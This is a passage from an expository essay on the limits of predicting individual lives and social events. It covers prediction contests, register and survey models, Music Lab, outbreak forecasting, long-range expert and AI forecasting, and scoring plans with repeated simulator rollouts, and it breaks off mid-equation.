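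Some of the causes came after the last survey at age nine, too late for any model to use. Bella had a happy childhood with two working parents. Then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella struggled at school and dropped out. Charles attended an online school and usually worked upstairs, where his parents could see him. In the one term the study measured, he worked in the basement, played video games and averaged 1.75 on a four-point scale, against a prediction of 3.15. His mother then banned him from working in the basement, and his grades recovered.

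In other cases the survey could have picked up the cause but did not. An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities, and her grandparents lent an address that got her into a better school. The survey had no record of this help, and Lola averaged 3.75 instead of the predicted 3.04. Hennessey had answered in the survey that she felt "not very close" to her mother, the most negative of four possible answers. In the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. Her average was 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71.

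Lundberg and colleagues divide the expected squared error of any prediction into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people with identical data. No model can remove it without new variables. Learning error is the average squared gap between the model's prediction for each group of people with identical data and that group's true average outcome. A larger sample or a better method can reduce it.

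Suppose a survey asks one yes-or-no question, and half of the children answer each way. Among those who answer no, half have a grade average of 2.0 and half 3.0, so the group's true average is 2.5. Among those who answer yes, half have 3.0 and half 4.0, so the true average is 3.5. The best prediction for each child is their group's average, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the irreducible error is 0.5², or 0.25.

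A real model has to estimate the two averages from a sample. With six children in each group, its estimates will typically be off by about 0.2, which adds a learning error of 0.25/6, or about 0.04, and brings the total error to 0.29. The variance of all the grades together is 0.5, so R² is 1 − 0.29/0.5, or 0.42. Even with an unlimited number of children, R² would reach only 0.50.

If a second question reduces the variance among children with identical answers from 0.25 to 0.24 but splits each group of six into two groups of three, the learning error doubles to 0.08 and the total error rises from 0.29 to 0.32. The predictions get worse even though the question is informative. With 600 children in each original group, the same question would have improved them.

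The Challenge had this problem on a large scale, with 12,942 variables and only about 2,100 families for the teams to learn from. Even if every variable had been a yes-or-no question, the possible sets of answers would have far outnumbered all the people who have ever lived. An expert who cut the list to 1,000 variables, and allowed them to combine only in pairs, would still have 500,500 numbers to estimate.

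We cannot tell from the interviews how much of the Challenge's error was of each kind. People also gave these accounts after the event, when it is easy to blame a child's fallen grades on a father's death, even though other children lose a parent and keep their grades. Still, Lundberg and colleagues looked for a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions, and did not find one.

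### National registers

One response to the Challenge was to use far more data. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) used the Danish national registers, which hold dated records of health, work, income and address for about six million people. Their model, life2vec, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. It treats each event as a short sentence and a life as a text. Using records from 2008 to 2015, it predicted which people aged 30 to 55 would die within the next four years.

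Savcisens and colleagues presented this as a challenge to the Fragile Families result and wrote that "accurate individual predictions are indeed possible". They scored their model, life2vec, with a version of the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guesses no better than chance and 1 for perfect predictions. It scored 0.41, 11% better than the baselines, which included life tables and simpler neural networks. The simpler models therefore achieved most of that accuracy with the same records.

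Treated as an ordinary correlation, life2vec's score of 0.41 corresponds to about 17% of the variation in who died, close to the Challenge's 19% for grades. The comparison is rough because the score is not an R². Death is also a favourable case for prediction, because the registers include diagnoses, and life2vec did better for people with more health records. The result improved on earlier mortality models but does not contradict the Challenge's findings.

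A Dutch contest called PreFer then compared how well registers and a survey could predict one outcome, whether people aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Teams could use data only up to 2020. The organisers' paper, *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024), describes the survey as "wide", with many questions, and the registers as "long", covering the whole population. Only the survey had information on intentions and on how happy couples were together.

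The contest ran in 2024, and Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, published the results. They used the F1 score, which combines two percentages. Precision is the share of people predicted to have a child who did have one, and recall is the share of people who had a child whom the model identified:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| | Survey | Registers |
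|---|---|---|
| People with known outcomes to learn from | 987 | about 4 million |
| F1 of a simple demographic model | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Best F1 of any team | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Precision of the best model | 91% | 55% |
| Recall of the best model | 66% | 64% |
| Estimated highest possible F1 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

The two best scores are not directly comparable, because a larger share of the survey sample had children, which raises F1. When Sivak and colleagues corrected for this, the survey model's score fell to 0.63, still slightly above the register model's 0.59. The survey model, based on fewer than a thousand questionnaires, also had a smaller squared error than the register model, based on four million records, when both predicted the same people.

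The survey's advantage came largely from asking people whether and when they intended to have a child. A model using only their answers scored 0.64, and 38% of the teams' survey models scored higher.

Two newer methods each scored 0.57, slightly below the winner, an established method that combines many decision trees. One was a transformer like life2vec, and the other was a language model trained further on life histories written out as text. The teams using them worked inside a secure computing environment, so more time and computing power might have produced better results. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child.

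Sivak and colleagues also estimated how well a perfect model could do. They simulated people for whom only age, partnership and intentions mattered, and who always acted on their intentions. Chance determined the rest, including when a couple conceives, whether the pregnancy lasts and whether contraception fails. For example, a couple with a 5% chance of conceiving each month has a one-in-four chance of not conceiving within 27 months, the cutoff for a birth within three years. A model given everything except these chance outcomes scored between 0.86 and 0.96, depending on the dataset and on how many simulated births resulted from failed contraception.

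Luck of this kind accounts for less than a third of the gap between the best model and a perfect score for the registers, and between a quarter and just over half of it for the survey. The real ceiling on accuracy is probably lower, because the simulation leaves out luck in finding a partner, staying healthy or keeping a job. But some of what it treats as luck may have biological causes that doctors could in principle measure.

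### Language models and 484 outcomes

Since 2025, several groups have written life histories as text and trained language models on them. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) did this to predict when people would move, and found that even compact models could use the long records effectively. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, trained a 24-billion-parameter language model on the histories of about 65,000 Germans. Given a person's history up to some point, it predicted the next event correctly 61.6% of the time, and both the event and the person's age 35.3% of the time. The best older method achieved 58.2% and 15.0%.

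The gain in timing is large, but some of these events are easy to predict. The end of military service almost always follows its start. Liu and colleagues also assigned retirement at 67 to everyone without a record of early retirement, so the model could predict those retirements by learning that rule. When death was the next event, the model predicted it only 29.8% of the time, though that was nearly three times the rate of the best older method.

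LifeSentence can also generate the events of the rest of a person's life, covering 23 years on average. Its sequences needed about eight changes to match the real ones, compared with 20 or more for sequences from other neural networks. But it produces a single future for each person, without reliable probabilities, so a planner could easily mistake a plausible biography for a forecast. Weather forecasters solve this problem with ensembles, and Liu and colleagues say their model needs something similar before anyone applies it to individuals.

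Some recent results address a different problem, though they can look like progress on this one. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model called Chiron, trained to predict answers and choices withheld from people's records. Its average accuracy was 0.50, compared with 0.39 to 0.42 for leading general-purpose language models. Most of these predictions fill gaps in what is known about a person now, so their accuracy is little evidence of how well the model could predict what will happen to that person in six years.

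The broadest test so far used the same American families. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the data up to age nine to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. These results come from half of the families, because Cantrell and colleagues are keeping the other half for a final check.

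They also borrowed the idea of skill from weather forecasting and compared each winning model with a regression on a single variable. The median gain in R² was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median gain was 0.06.

The most predictable outcomes included whether the caregiver was married to the child's other biological parent (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). Most of these change slowly or follow a well-known pattern of growth. The child's sex and height percentile at age nine predicted height almost as accurately as the winning model did. Outcomes that combine answers to several questions had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the others. This is probably because chance variation partly cancels out in a combined measure, as it does in a seasonal average of the weather.

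Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods and did not test the newest models, so better models might raise these figures. But it is no longer plausible that the six outcomes in the Fragile Families Challenge happened to be unusually hard to predict.

### Small samples, coarse questions and rare events

In 2020, one could reasonably object that 2,100 families were too few to learn from, and PreFer has since tested this for births. Sample size does matter: when Sivak and colleagues trained the best register model on a sample as small as the survey's, its F1 fell from 0.59 to 0.50. But records beyond about 100,000 people hardly improved its predictions, and the survey model's gains became small after about 1,000 people. This fits Lundberg and colleagues' division of the error, in which adding people reduces only the learning error. A method that can use finer detail might keep improving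 for longer.

The objection that surveys measure people too coarsely has held up better. In PreFer, a single question about intentions was more useful for prediction than decades of tax and employment records, and there may be other such questions that nobody has asked. When Sivak and colleagues also gave the survey model the register model's predictions, its score rose from 0.63 to 0.68 on the people with both kinds of data.

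R² makes a model of rare events look worse than it is. Suppose again that 5% of households are evicted, and that a model identifies a tenth of households with a 20% risk, while the rest have a 3.3% risk. Its R² is only about 0.05, the same as the best eviction score in the Challenge. Yet a city that could afford to help a tenth of its households would reach 40% of those facing eviction by using this model, four times as many as by choosing at random. Most of the chosen households would not have been evicted, however, so the model would be a poor reason to refuse someone a lease. Rarity also can't explain the low scores for grades and grit, since every child has some level of both.

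Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object more generally that error that is irreducible with one set of variables may disappear with another, so irreducibility is a property of the data rather than of the life being predicted. They divide reducible error into errors from measuring the outcome badly, measuring the predictors badly and fitting the wrong model. They argue that because nobody can know when all of these are gone, nobody can say how predictable an outcome is.

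This is true of the Challenge, whose results could not show whether predictions failed because the survey data were poor or because the children's lives were unpredictable. But it is too strong as a general rule. PreFer's simulation estimates a rough upper limit on predictive accuracy from known sources of chance, so it does not need perfect data. To beat that limit, a forecaster would need details of individual menstrual cycles and events inside cells, which no survey or register is likely to contain.

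### Low R² is not evidence of chaos

These contests give only a rough estimate of a practical horizon. Most outcomes are hard to predict six years ahead with the questions researchers have asked and the methods they have tried. Finding an intrinsic horizon would require near-perfect knowledge of people and their surroundings, which no contest has come close to having.

Chaos is an even more specific claim, and none of these studies measured a Lyapunov exponent. Measuring one would require many pairs of people who start in almost the same state, frequent measurements of how far their lives diverge, and a way to separate the growth of earlier differences from the effects of new shocks. Twin experiments are impossible because nobody can rerun Bella's childhood with her father alive.

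A single R² cannot replace that measurement. If 19% of the variation in grades came from lasting differences between children and the rest were fresh luck every year, the best forecast would have an R² of 0.19 whether it looked one year ahead or six. Errors would not grow with time, and there would be no chaos. In a chaotic process, next month's grades could be almost perfectly predictable, but R² could fall to 0.19 after six years and later to zero. The Challenge, which had a single gap of six years, would have given the same result in both cases.

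The simpler explanation fits the evidence from the Challenge quite well. A benchmark model that used only four facts, most of them lasting, did almost as well as the winners. Similarly, someone who knows that Cairo is warmer than Oslo can predict a good deal about their temperatures without knowing today's weather. Lasting facts like these can keep R² above zero for decades, even if no one can predict how a particular life will change.

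Lundberg and colleagues' interviews are not clear evidence of chaos either. Charles's bad term was a small disturbance that faded once his mother stepped in, whereas in a chaotic system it would have grown. Bella's life changed course after a very large shock. That shock might have had a tiny cause, as when a few seconds determine whether a driver has an accident, so the interviews do not rule out chaos. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that research on the limits of weather forecasting could guide further work on lives, but they do not estimate how errors grow.

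A planner may not need to predict individual lives. Suppose a school reform raises grades by 0.1 on average, pupils' grades have a standard deviation of 0.7, and half of the pupils take part. Knowing who took part would raise R² by only about 0.005, too little to stand out in a prediction contest. Yet a randomised trial with 2,000 pupils in each group would usually detect the effect, because individual luck largely averages out within each group.

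A simulator could therefore be useless for predicting Bella's grades and still rank two reforms correctly, if it got the effects of the reforms right. The contests did not test whether models could estimate such effects. Their models learned what usually happens to people in their existing circumstances. For example, a woman's stated wish for a child is an excellent predictor of a birth, but it can't be used to estimate how many more births a new child allowance would bring.

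## Repeated social worlds and forecasts of public events

In 2006 the sociologist Matthew Salganik, who later organised the Fragile Families Challenge, and two colleagues released the same songs to eight separate groups of listeners and compared which songs became popular in each. Their experiment, Music Lab, is the nearest social equivalent of a twin experiment. The match is loose because each group contained different people, which is a much larger difference than a hundredth of a degree.

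### Eight copies of one market

Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, recruited 14,341 participants, mostly from a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to a song, rate it from one to five stars and then download it. Some were randomly assigned to an independent group and saw only the names of bands and songs. The others were assigned to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads.

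The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, so participants had to look for the popular ones. The second time, the songs in each world appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top.

The researchers measured a song's unpredictability by averaging the differences in its share of all downloads between every pair of worlds. If a song had 2%, 5% and 11% of downloads in three worlds, the differences would be 3, 6 and 9 percentage points, and their average 6. Chance would produce some difference even if people didn't influence each other, so the researchers also split the independent group into random halves 1,000 times and compared the two halves each time.

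In both experiments, the worlds differed from each other significantly more than the halves did. Success was also more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, where the download counts were more prominent. Watts wrote in a 2007 *New York Times* article that "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, came first in one world and 40th in another. It had come 26th in the independent group.

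Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. They found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. They suspect that social influence is much stronger in real markets, which have advertising, critics and friends who talk to each other. That seems likely for music, but it is less clear for products that people know well or pay a lot for, since the listeners in the experiment had never heard of the bands and risked nothing by following other people's choices.

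A simple model shows how early luck can last. Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each, and every new listener chooses between them in proportion to their downloads so far. If song A has a downloads and song B has b, then

P(next listener chooses A) = a/(a + b)

Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn. At the start, A's eventual share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The first few dozen listeners largely determine that share. Once A has 60 downloads and B has 40, A's eventual share will probably be within about five points of 60%.

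This differs from chaos because the songs' shares of downloads settle down and then hardly change, while twin weather simulations drift apart until they no longer resemble each other. A forecaster who can wait for the first hundred downloads can predict the rest quite well, however far ahead the end is. A record company has to choose which song to release before there are any downloads to use.

### Predicting retweets before the first one

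In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict success, measured by how many times people on Twitter would retweet a link, from information available beforehand. They avoided waiting for early results, which they call "peeking", because such predictions come too late for some decisions. A film's opening weekend, for example, is a good guide to its total earnings but no help to a studio deciding which film to make.

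"Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems" used 852 million tweets from February 2015 to predict how widely a tweet would be shared, training its models on the first three weeks and testing them on the last. A tweet's content predicted almost nothing, with an R² below 0.05 even when the model also included the link's past success. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, raised R² to nearly 0.2. Adding the user's past success raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for the tweets with the most complete data. Nothing else raised it much, and the user's past success alone predicted almost as well as all the information together.

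The remaining half of the variation could be luck, or it could depend on things the models did not know. To separate the two, Martin and colleagues built an artificial Twitter with 7 million users, in which each person who shared a link had some chance of passing it to each follower. They chose 10,000 starting users and 800 levels of infectiousness, and simulated every combination 1,000 times, for a total of 8 billion cascades. An observer with perfect knowledge of the user and the link would achieve

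R² = 1 − (average variance among repeats of the same start) / (variance of all cascades)

If every link was equally infectious, R² was 0.93 at realistic levels of infectiousness. If infectiousness averaged 0.2 new sharers per sharer and varied by just 15% between links, R² fell to 0.60, even though the observer still knew each link's infectiousness exactly. This is probably because the more infectious links produce larger cascades, whose sizes vary more from one repeat to the next.

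Imperfect knowledge further reduced the maximum predictive accuracy. In a world where all links were equally infectious, with an average of 0.3, increasing the error in the observer's estimate from 20% to 30% reduced R² from 0.8 to below 0.6.

The simulations do not prove that 0.48 was close to the limit for the real Twitter, because nobody knows how much the infectiousness of real links varies, and the contagion model leaves out the way friends cluster together. The models of 2015 used little information about a tweet's content beyond its broad topic, so a language model given the full text might do better. But the text could at most reveal how infectious the tweet was, which the observer in the simulations already knew.

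### Why an epidemic's peak is hard to date

Diseases spread by similar rules, and chance has a similar effect on them. Let R be the average number of people whom each patient infects. When R is below 1, an outbreak eventually dies out, after 1/(1 − R) cases on average. In the simplest random model of an outbreak, the standard deviation of its final size, divided by that average, is

CV = √(R(1 + R)/(1 − R))

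When each patient infects an average of 0.8 others (R = 0.8), the average outbreak has five cases, but the standard deviation is about 13. More than half of such outbreaks end with the first patient, and a few reach dozens of cases. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* uses a model of this kind and finds that the standard deviation exceeds the mean unless R is below about 0.41, which requires patients to recover or be isolated at least 2.41 times as fast as they infect others. The calculation assumes that the forecaster knows both rates exactly. It does not cover diseases whose rates change during the outbreak, as they did for SARS.

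For a larger epidemic, hospitals want to know when the number of new cases will peak. Forecasters often fit a curve such as the Richards model,

dC/dt = rC(1 − (C/K)ᵃ)

where C is the number of cases so far, K is the eventual total, r is the early growth rate, and a controls the shape of the curve. The peak depends on K, but K has almost no effect on the early data.

Suppose two epidemics have the same r, with a equal to 1, and eventual totals of 10,000 and 20,000. At 100 cases, the first is growing at 99% of its original rate and the second at 99.5%, a difference that ordinary day-to-day variation in case counts would hide. The difference is obvious at 5,000 cases, when the first is growing at half its original rate and the second at three quarters, but by then the first epidemic has already reached its peak.

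*Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* applies the Richards model to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, which came in two waves. The case curve turned on 25 March, 27 April and 24 May, and the model could detect these turns only 10, 5 and 7 days later, respectively. Infections had levelled off five days before the first turn in cases, so anyone using this method could have known about the levelling off only 15 days after it happened.

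The model estimated an eventual total of 223 cases (range 200 to 247) when fitted to data up to 25 May, one day after the last turning point. Four more days of data raised the estimate to 271. By early June it had settled at about 249, just outside the first range. The second turning point was the start of a new wave, which no curve fitted to the first wave could have predicted.

An outbreak can be hard to forecast even without chaos, because the early data are compatible with very different later courses and people change the course by isolating patients or by relaxing precautions too soon.

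### Borders and bombs, 25 years ahead

Forecasts of wars, elections and treaties have no simulated twins, so researchers score them against what happened. The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score,

(f − x)²

where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

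A forecaster can get a low score without any skill. If only 5% of the events in a set of questions happen, a forecaster who says 5% every time will average 0.05 without reading the questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests language models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, therefore compares their scores with that of a base-rate forecast, much as weather forecasts are compared with climatology.

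The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting expert forecasts of world politics in the 1980s, most of them for one to five years ahead. Specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, and had trouble beating base rates on changes of leader or policy and on economic indicators. Accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead, at a rate that depended on the region, period and subject.

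Tetlock also asked a few questions about much longer periods. Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 judged how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last period ended in 2022. The table gives the forecasters' average Brier scores.

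| Lead time | Nuclear: base rate | Nuclear: non-specialists | Nuclear: specialists | Borders: base rate | Borders: non-specialists | Borders: specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Errors grew with lead time partly because more had changed. Borders had changed in 10% of the cases after five years and in 23% after 25, so the base-rate forecast got worse too. The forecasters' error on borders was about a third smaller than the base-rate forecast's at five and ten years, but only about an eighth smaller at 25. The nuclear specialists' error was still half that of the base-rate forecast after 25 years. By this measure, border forecasts were nearing their predictability horizon at 25 years, but the specialists' nuclear forecasts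 were not.

The nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years, and 9% to the rest. It probably helped them that building a bomb takes years of visible effort and well-understood engineering. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that forecasters of secession have nothing comparable to guide them, and specialists in that subject had no advantage over other forecasters.

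The sample is very small. All the nuclear successes come from three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, and only 15 of the forecasters counted as nuclear specialists. The baseline was also odd. It used the true frequency of change, which was known only in hindsight, but it gave Sweden the same risk as Pakistan, so anyone who followed the news could have improved on it.

In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock and colleagues count the study as evidence against two common claims: that specialists hardly beat well-informed generalists, and that accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead. The nuclear results challenge the first claim, but the second is harder to dismiss because every group's scores got worse from 5 to 10 years and again from 10 to 25.

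They also extrapolate the trend and find that border forecasts would become no better than a coin toss just after 50 years. A coin toss is too easy a test for rare events. The base-rate forecast already beat a coin toss comfortably at 25 years, so the border forecasts would probably stop being useful well before year 50.

### AI forecasters in 2026

AI systems have recently matched, or nearly matched, the best human forecasters. ForecastBench, an ongoing test, compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction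 markets.

The human forecasts date from 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to estimate how superforecasters would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters "left the track two years ago". Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair. The institute itself warns that its estimate becomes less reliable with time.

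Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the problem by giving professionals and AI systems the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still each beat every bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in another Metaculus contest.

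The best of these systems combine several models and use elaborate news searches. Language models with ordinary research tools do less well. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), the most accurate of 12 models picked the right outcome 58% of the time, compared with 65% for market prices. Without tools, the same model was right 44% of the time.

Most of these results cover lead times of weeks or months. In spring 2026, Metaculus scored its bots on 297 questions that all resolved between January and May. An earlier comparison, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), used data from two quarters of a Metaculus tournament. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that most ForecastBench questions resolved so far are short-range. No current model has existed long enough to have a five-year record, and testing one on past decades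 is a poor substitute because its training data covers them.

Even if AI systems forecast as well as people, both may do little better than base rates at a given lead time. To find how far ahead AI systems can usefully predict, researchers would have to compare them with base rates separately at each lead time, as Tetlock and colleagues did with people.

Besides forecasts of what will happen, planners need two other kinds, which Alexander (2026) distinguishes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. A conditional forecast gives the chance of an outcome if some event occurs, such as a recession if the opposition wins. A causal forecast gives the difference the event would make to that chance. The two can differ because a weak economy may both help the opposition win and lead to a recession. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems were significantly worse at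 conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts there told Alexander that the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

Alexander suggests that an AI could reach a causal forecast by splitting a conditional one into many cases, a task that would be tedious for people. Ten yes-or-no facts about the world give 1,024 combinations, and the AI could compare the two election results within each. This works only if the list includes everything that affects both the election and the economy, and leaves out consequences of the election, such as a new tax law. Holding those consequences fixed would remove part of the effect the planner wants to estimate.

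Nobody can check such a forecast by holding a real election both ways, so the Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision, and play both versions many times to measure the decision's effect, as in a twin experiment. A good score would be encouraging, but unlike real politics, *Freeciv* has fixed rules and players who cannot read the forecasts.

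### When a forecast changes what it predicts

*Leading the Herd Astray* describes a second music market, with 12,207 participants, in which Salganik and Watts tested the effect of false information. After a period of normal downloading, they inverted the popularity chart so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false ranking became true over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered. A false forecast of success can therefore create the success it predicts, though in this market it could not do so for every song indefinitely.

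A forecaster who knows how people will react can sometimes allow for the reaction. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed this in 1954, as did Herbert Simon in the same year. Suppose a city publishes a forecast f of the share of drivers who will use a tunnel tomorrow, and that drivers avoid the tunnel if they expect it to be busy. The share who actually use it is

g(f) = 0.8 − 0.6f

If the city forecasts 80%, only 32% will come. If it then forecasts 32%, about 61% will come. But if it forecasts 50%, 50% will come. A published forecast f is correct when f = g(f), where g(f) is the turnout after the city publishes f. Mathematicians call such an f a fixed point.

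Such a forecast always exists if the reaction is continuous, meaning that a slightly different forecast changes behaviour only slightly. Because shares lie between 0 and 1, the difference g(f) − f cannot be negative when f is 0 or positive when f is 1. It must therefore equal zero for some f from 0 to 1, and that forecast is correct. If the reaction is all-or-nothing, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose every driver avoids the tunnel when the forecast is 50% or more, and every driver uses it when the forecast is lower. Then any share the city publishes will be wrong.

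There may also be more than one fixed point. A forecast that 5% of depositors will withdraw their money may keep the others calm and come true, while a forecast of 95% may start a run on the bank and also come true. If both would come true, the bank's regulator cannot use accuracy to choose which to publish, and a forecaster judged only on accuracy would have no reason to prefer the calm outcome.

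The opposite problem arises with epidemics. A warning of 10,000 cases may lead a city to close its schools and end up with only 1,000 cases. The forecast was wrong, but publishing it may have been the right decision. To judge the forecast fairly, researchers would need to know what would have happened without the warning.

Finding a fixed point requires a good model of how people react to the forecast, which the city in this example already had. A real city would have to learn from earlier forecasts how drivers react, and drivers may react differently once they know how the city makes its forecasts.

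### Societies simulated with language models

Some researchers hope to supply these reactions by simulating the people. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each. They gave a language model each person's transcript and asked it to answer questions as that person would. On a long-running American social survey, the model's answers matched 69% of the participants' answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answer 81% of the time, so the model was about 85% as accurate at reproducing their answers as they were.

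The simulated people also took part in five experiments from earlier studies. The same four of the five original effects appeared among both the real and the simulated participants. For a planner this is more encouraging than the survey result, because an experiment measures the effect of an action. But these experiments measured only the immediate responses of separate individuals.

Later tests gave weaker results for individuals. In 2025 Olivier Toubia and colleagues compared people with simulated copies of them in 19 new studies, and the average correlation between a person's answers and the copy's was only about 0.2. The copies also varied less than the people. Even Chiron, the 2026 model that Ye and colleagues trained for such predictions, was often wrong.

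Accurate answers from individuals would not be enough to predict a society. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave an example in 1978 in which 100 people are in a square, and each will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. The first person needs no other rioters, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the second person needed two other rioters instead of one, the first would riot alone.

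A simulator that got 99 of these 100 people exactly right could therefore be completely wrong about the crowd. Simulating people who vary too little is especially risky, because a riot needs a few unusually willing people to start it. Adding more simulated people does not help if they all share the same fault.

The studies by Park and colleagues and by Toubia and colleagues scored simulated people on their individual answers. Neither study let the simulated people influence each other or tested how well they reproduced changes in a society over time. Such a test would have to let them interact and compare the results with what a real group did later, on events that the language model had not read about.

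Music Lab suggests how to score such a test. Researchers could run a new music market with several worlds of real listeners, and simulate the same market many times with artificial listeners. A good simulator should reproduce how unequal success was, how much the worlds differed, and how often the best songs failed, though it could not be expected to name the winning song in each world. To be useful to a planner, it should also predict how those results change when the website starts listing the most popular songs first.

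## What happens when plans are scored inside a chaotic simulator

Chaos makes a single rollout useless as a forecast past the predictability horizon, because the rollout shows only one possible future and gives no indication of whether that future will happen. But a planner can also run the same plan many times and average the scores, and that average may still be reliable.

Suppose a water company is choosing between two rules for releasing water from a reservoir, and simulates 30 years under each. No rollout can predict whether there will be a drought in year 12, but a good simulator can estimate the average shortage under each rule.

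### How many rollouts a comparison takes

Say the better rule has an average payoff of 101 and the other 100, and the luck of the weather gives both payoffs a standard deviation of 10. The company runs each rule n times, with slightly different starting states and fresh random noise. The standard error of the difference between the two average scores is

SE = 10 × √(2/n)

With 800 rollouts of each rule, the standard error of the difference is 0.5, so the true difference of 1 is two standard errors. With one rollout of each, the standard error is 14, and the better rule scores better only 53% of the time. One real trial of each rule would take 30 years and be just as uninformative.

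More rollouts help only if the simulator gets the difference between the plans roughly right. The last column of the table shows results for a simulator whose model error favours the worse plan by 1.5, which is more than the true difference.

| Rollouts per plan | Standard error | Chance that the better plan scores higher: accurate simulator | Chance that the better plan scores higher: biased simulator |
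|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 53% | 49% |
| 100 | 1.4 | 76% | 36% |
| 800 | 0.5 | 98% | 16% |
| 3,200 | 0.25 | over 99.9% | 2% |

In the biased simulator, extra rollouts only make the planner more confident in the wrong plan. The spread of the scores doesn't reveal the bias, because every rollout shares it. A simulator that ranks the plans correctly but understates the difference between them is less harmful. If it shows a third of the true difference, as in the earlier example of models that make winters too noisy, the planner needs nine times as many rollouts to tell the plans apart.

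Planners can often save rollouts by running both plans from the same starting state with the same random draws, so shared luck cancels out. If the paired scores have a correlation of r, the number of pairs needed falls from 800 to 800(1 − r), or 8 when r is 0.99. But in a chaotic simulator, the difference between the plans acts like the small disturbance in a twin experiment and makes the paired runs drift apart. For payoffs that arrive well past the horizon, r falls towards zero and the planner needs all 800 pairs again.

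Some plans have no effect on the average outcome. For example, the single push to Lorenz's 1963 equations makes rollouts look completely different, but the averages with and without it settle on the same number, so they give the planner no basis for choosing between the two.

A planner who compares many such plans can easily mistake luck for quality. Among 1,000 equally good plans with 800 rollouts each, the top scorer will look about 1.1 better than the average plan by chance alone. Rerunning the winner with fresh random draws exposes this kind of luck, but not a plan that won because of an error in the simulator, since the rerun repeats the error.

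### Why gradients fail sooner

A plan may have thousands of adjustable numbers, and comparing alternatives two at a time is slow. Planners therefore like to use the gradient of the score, which lets them adjust all the numbers at once. Vonich and Hakim used the same kind of calculation to adjust GraphCast's starting state.

The calculation multiplies together the effects of single steps. If sₜ is the state on day t, the effect of a small change on day 0 on the state at day T is

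∂s_T/∂s₀ = (∂s_T/∂s_T₋₁) × … × (∂s₂/∂s₁) × (∂s₁/∂s₀)

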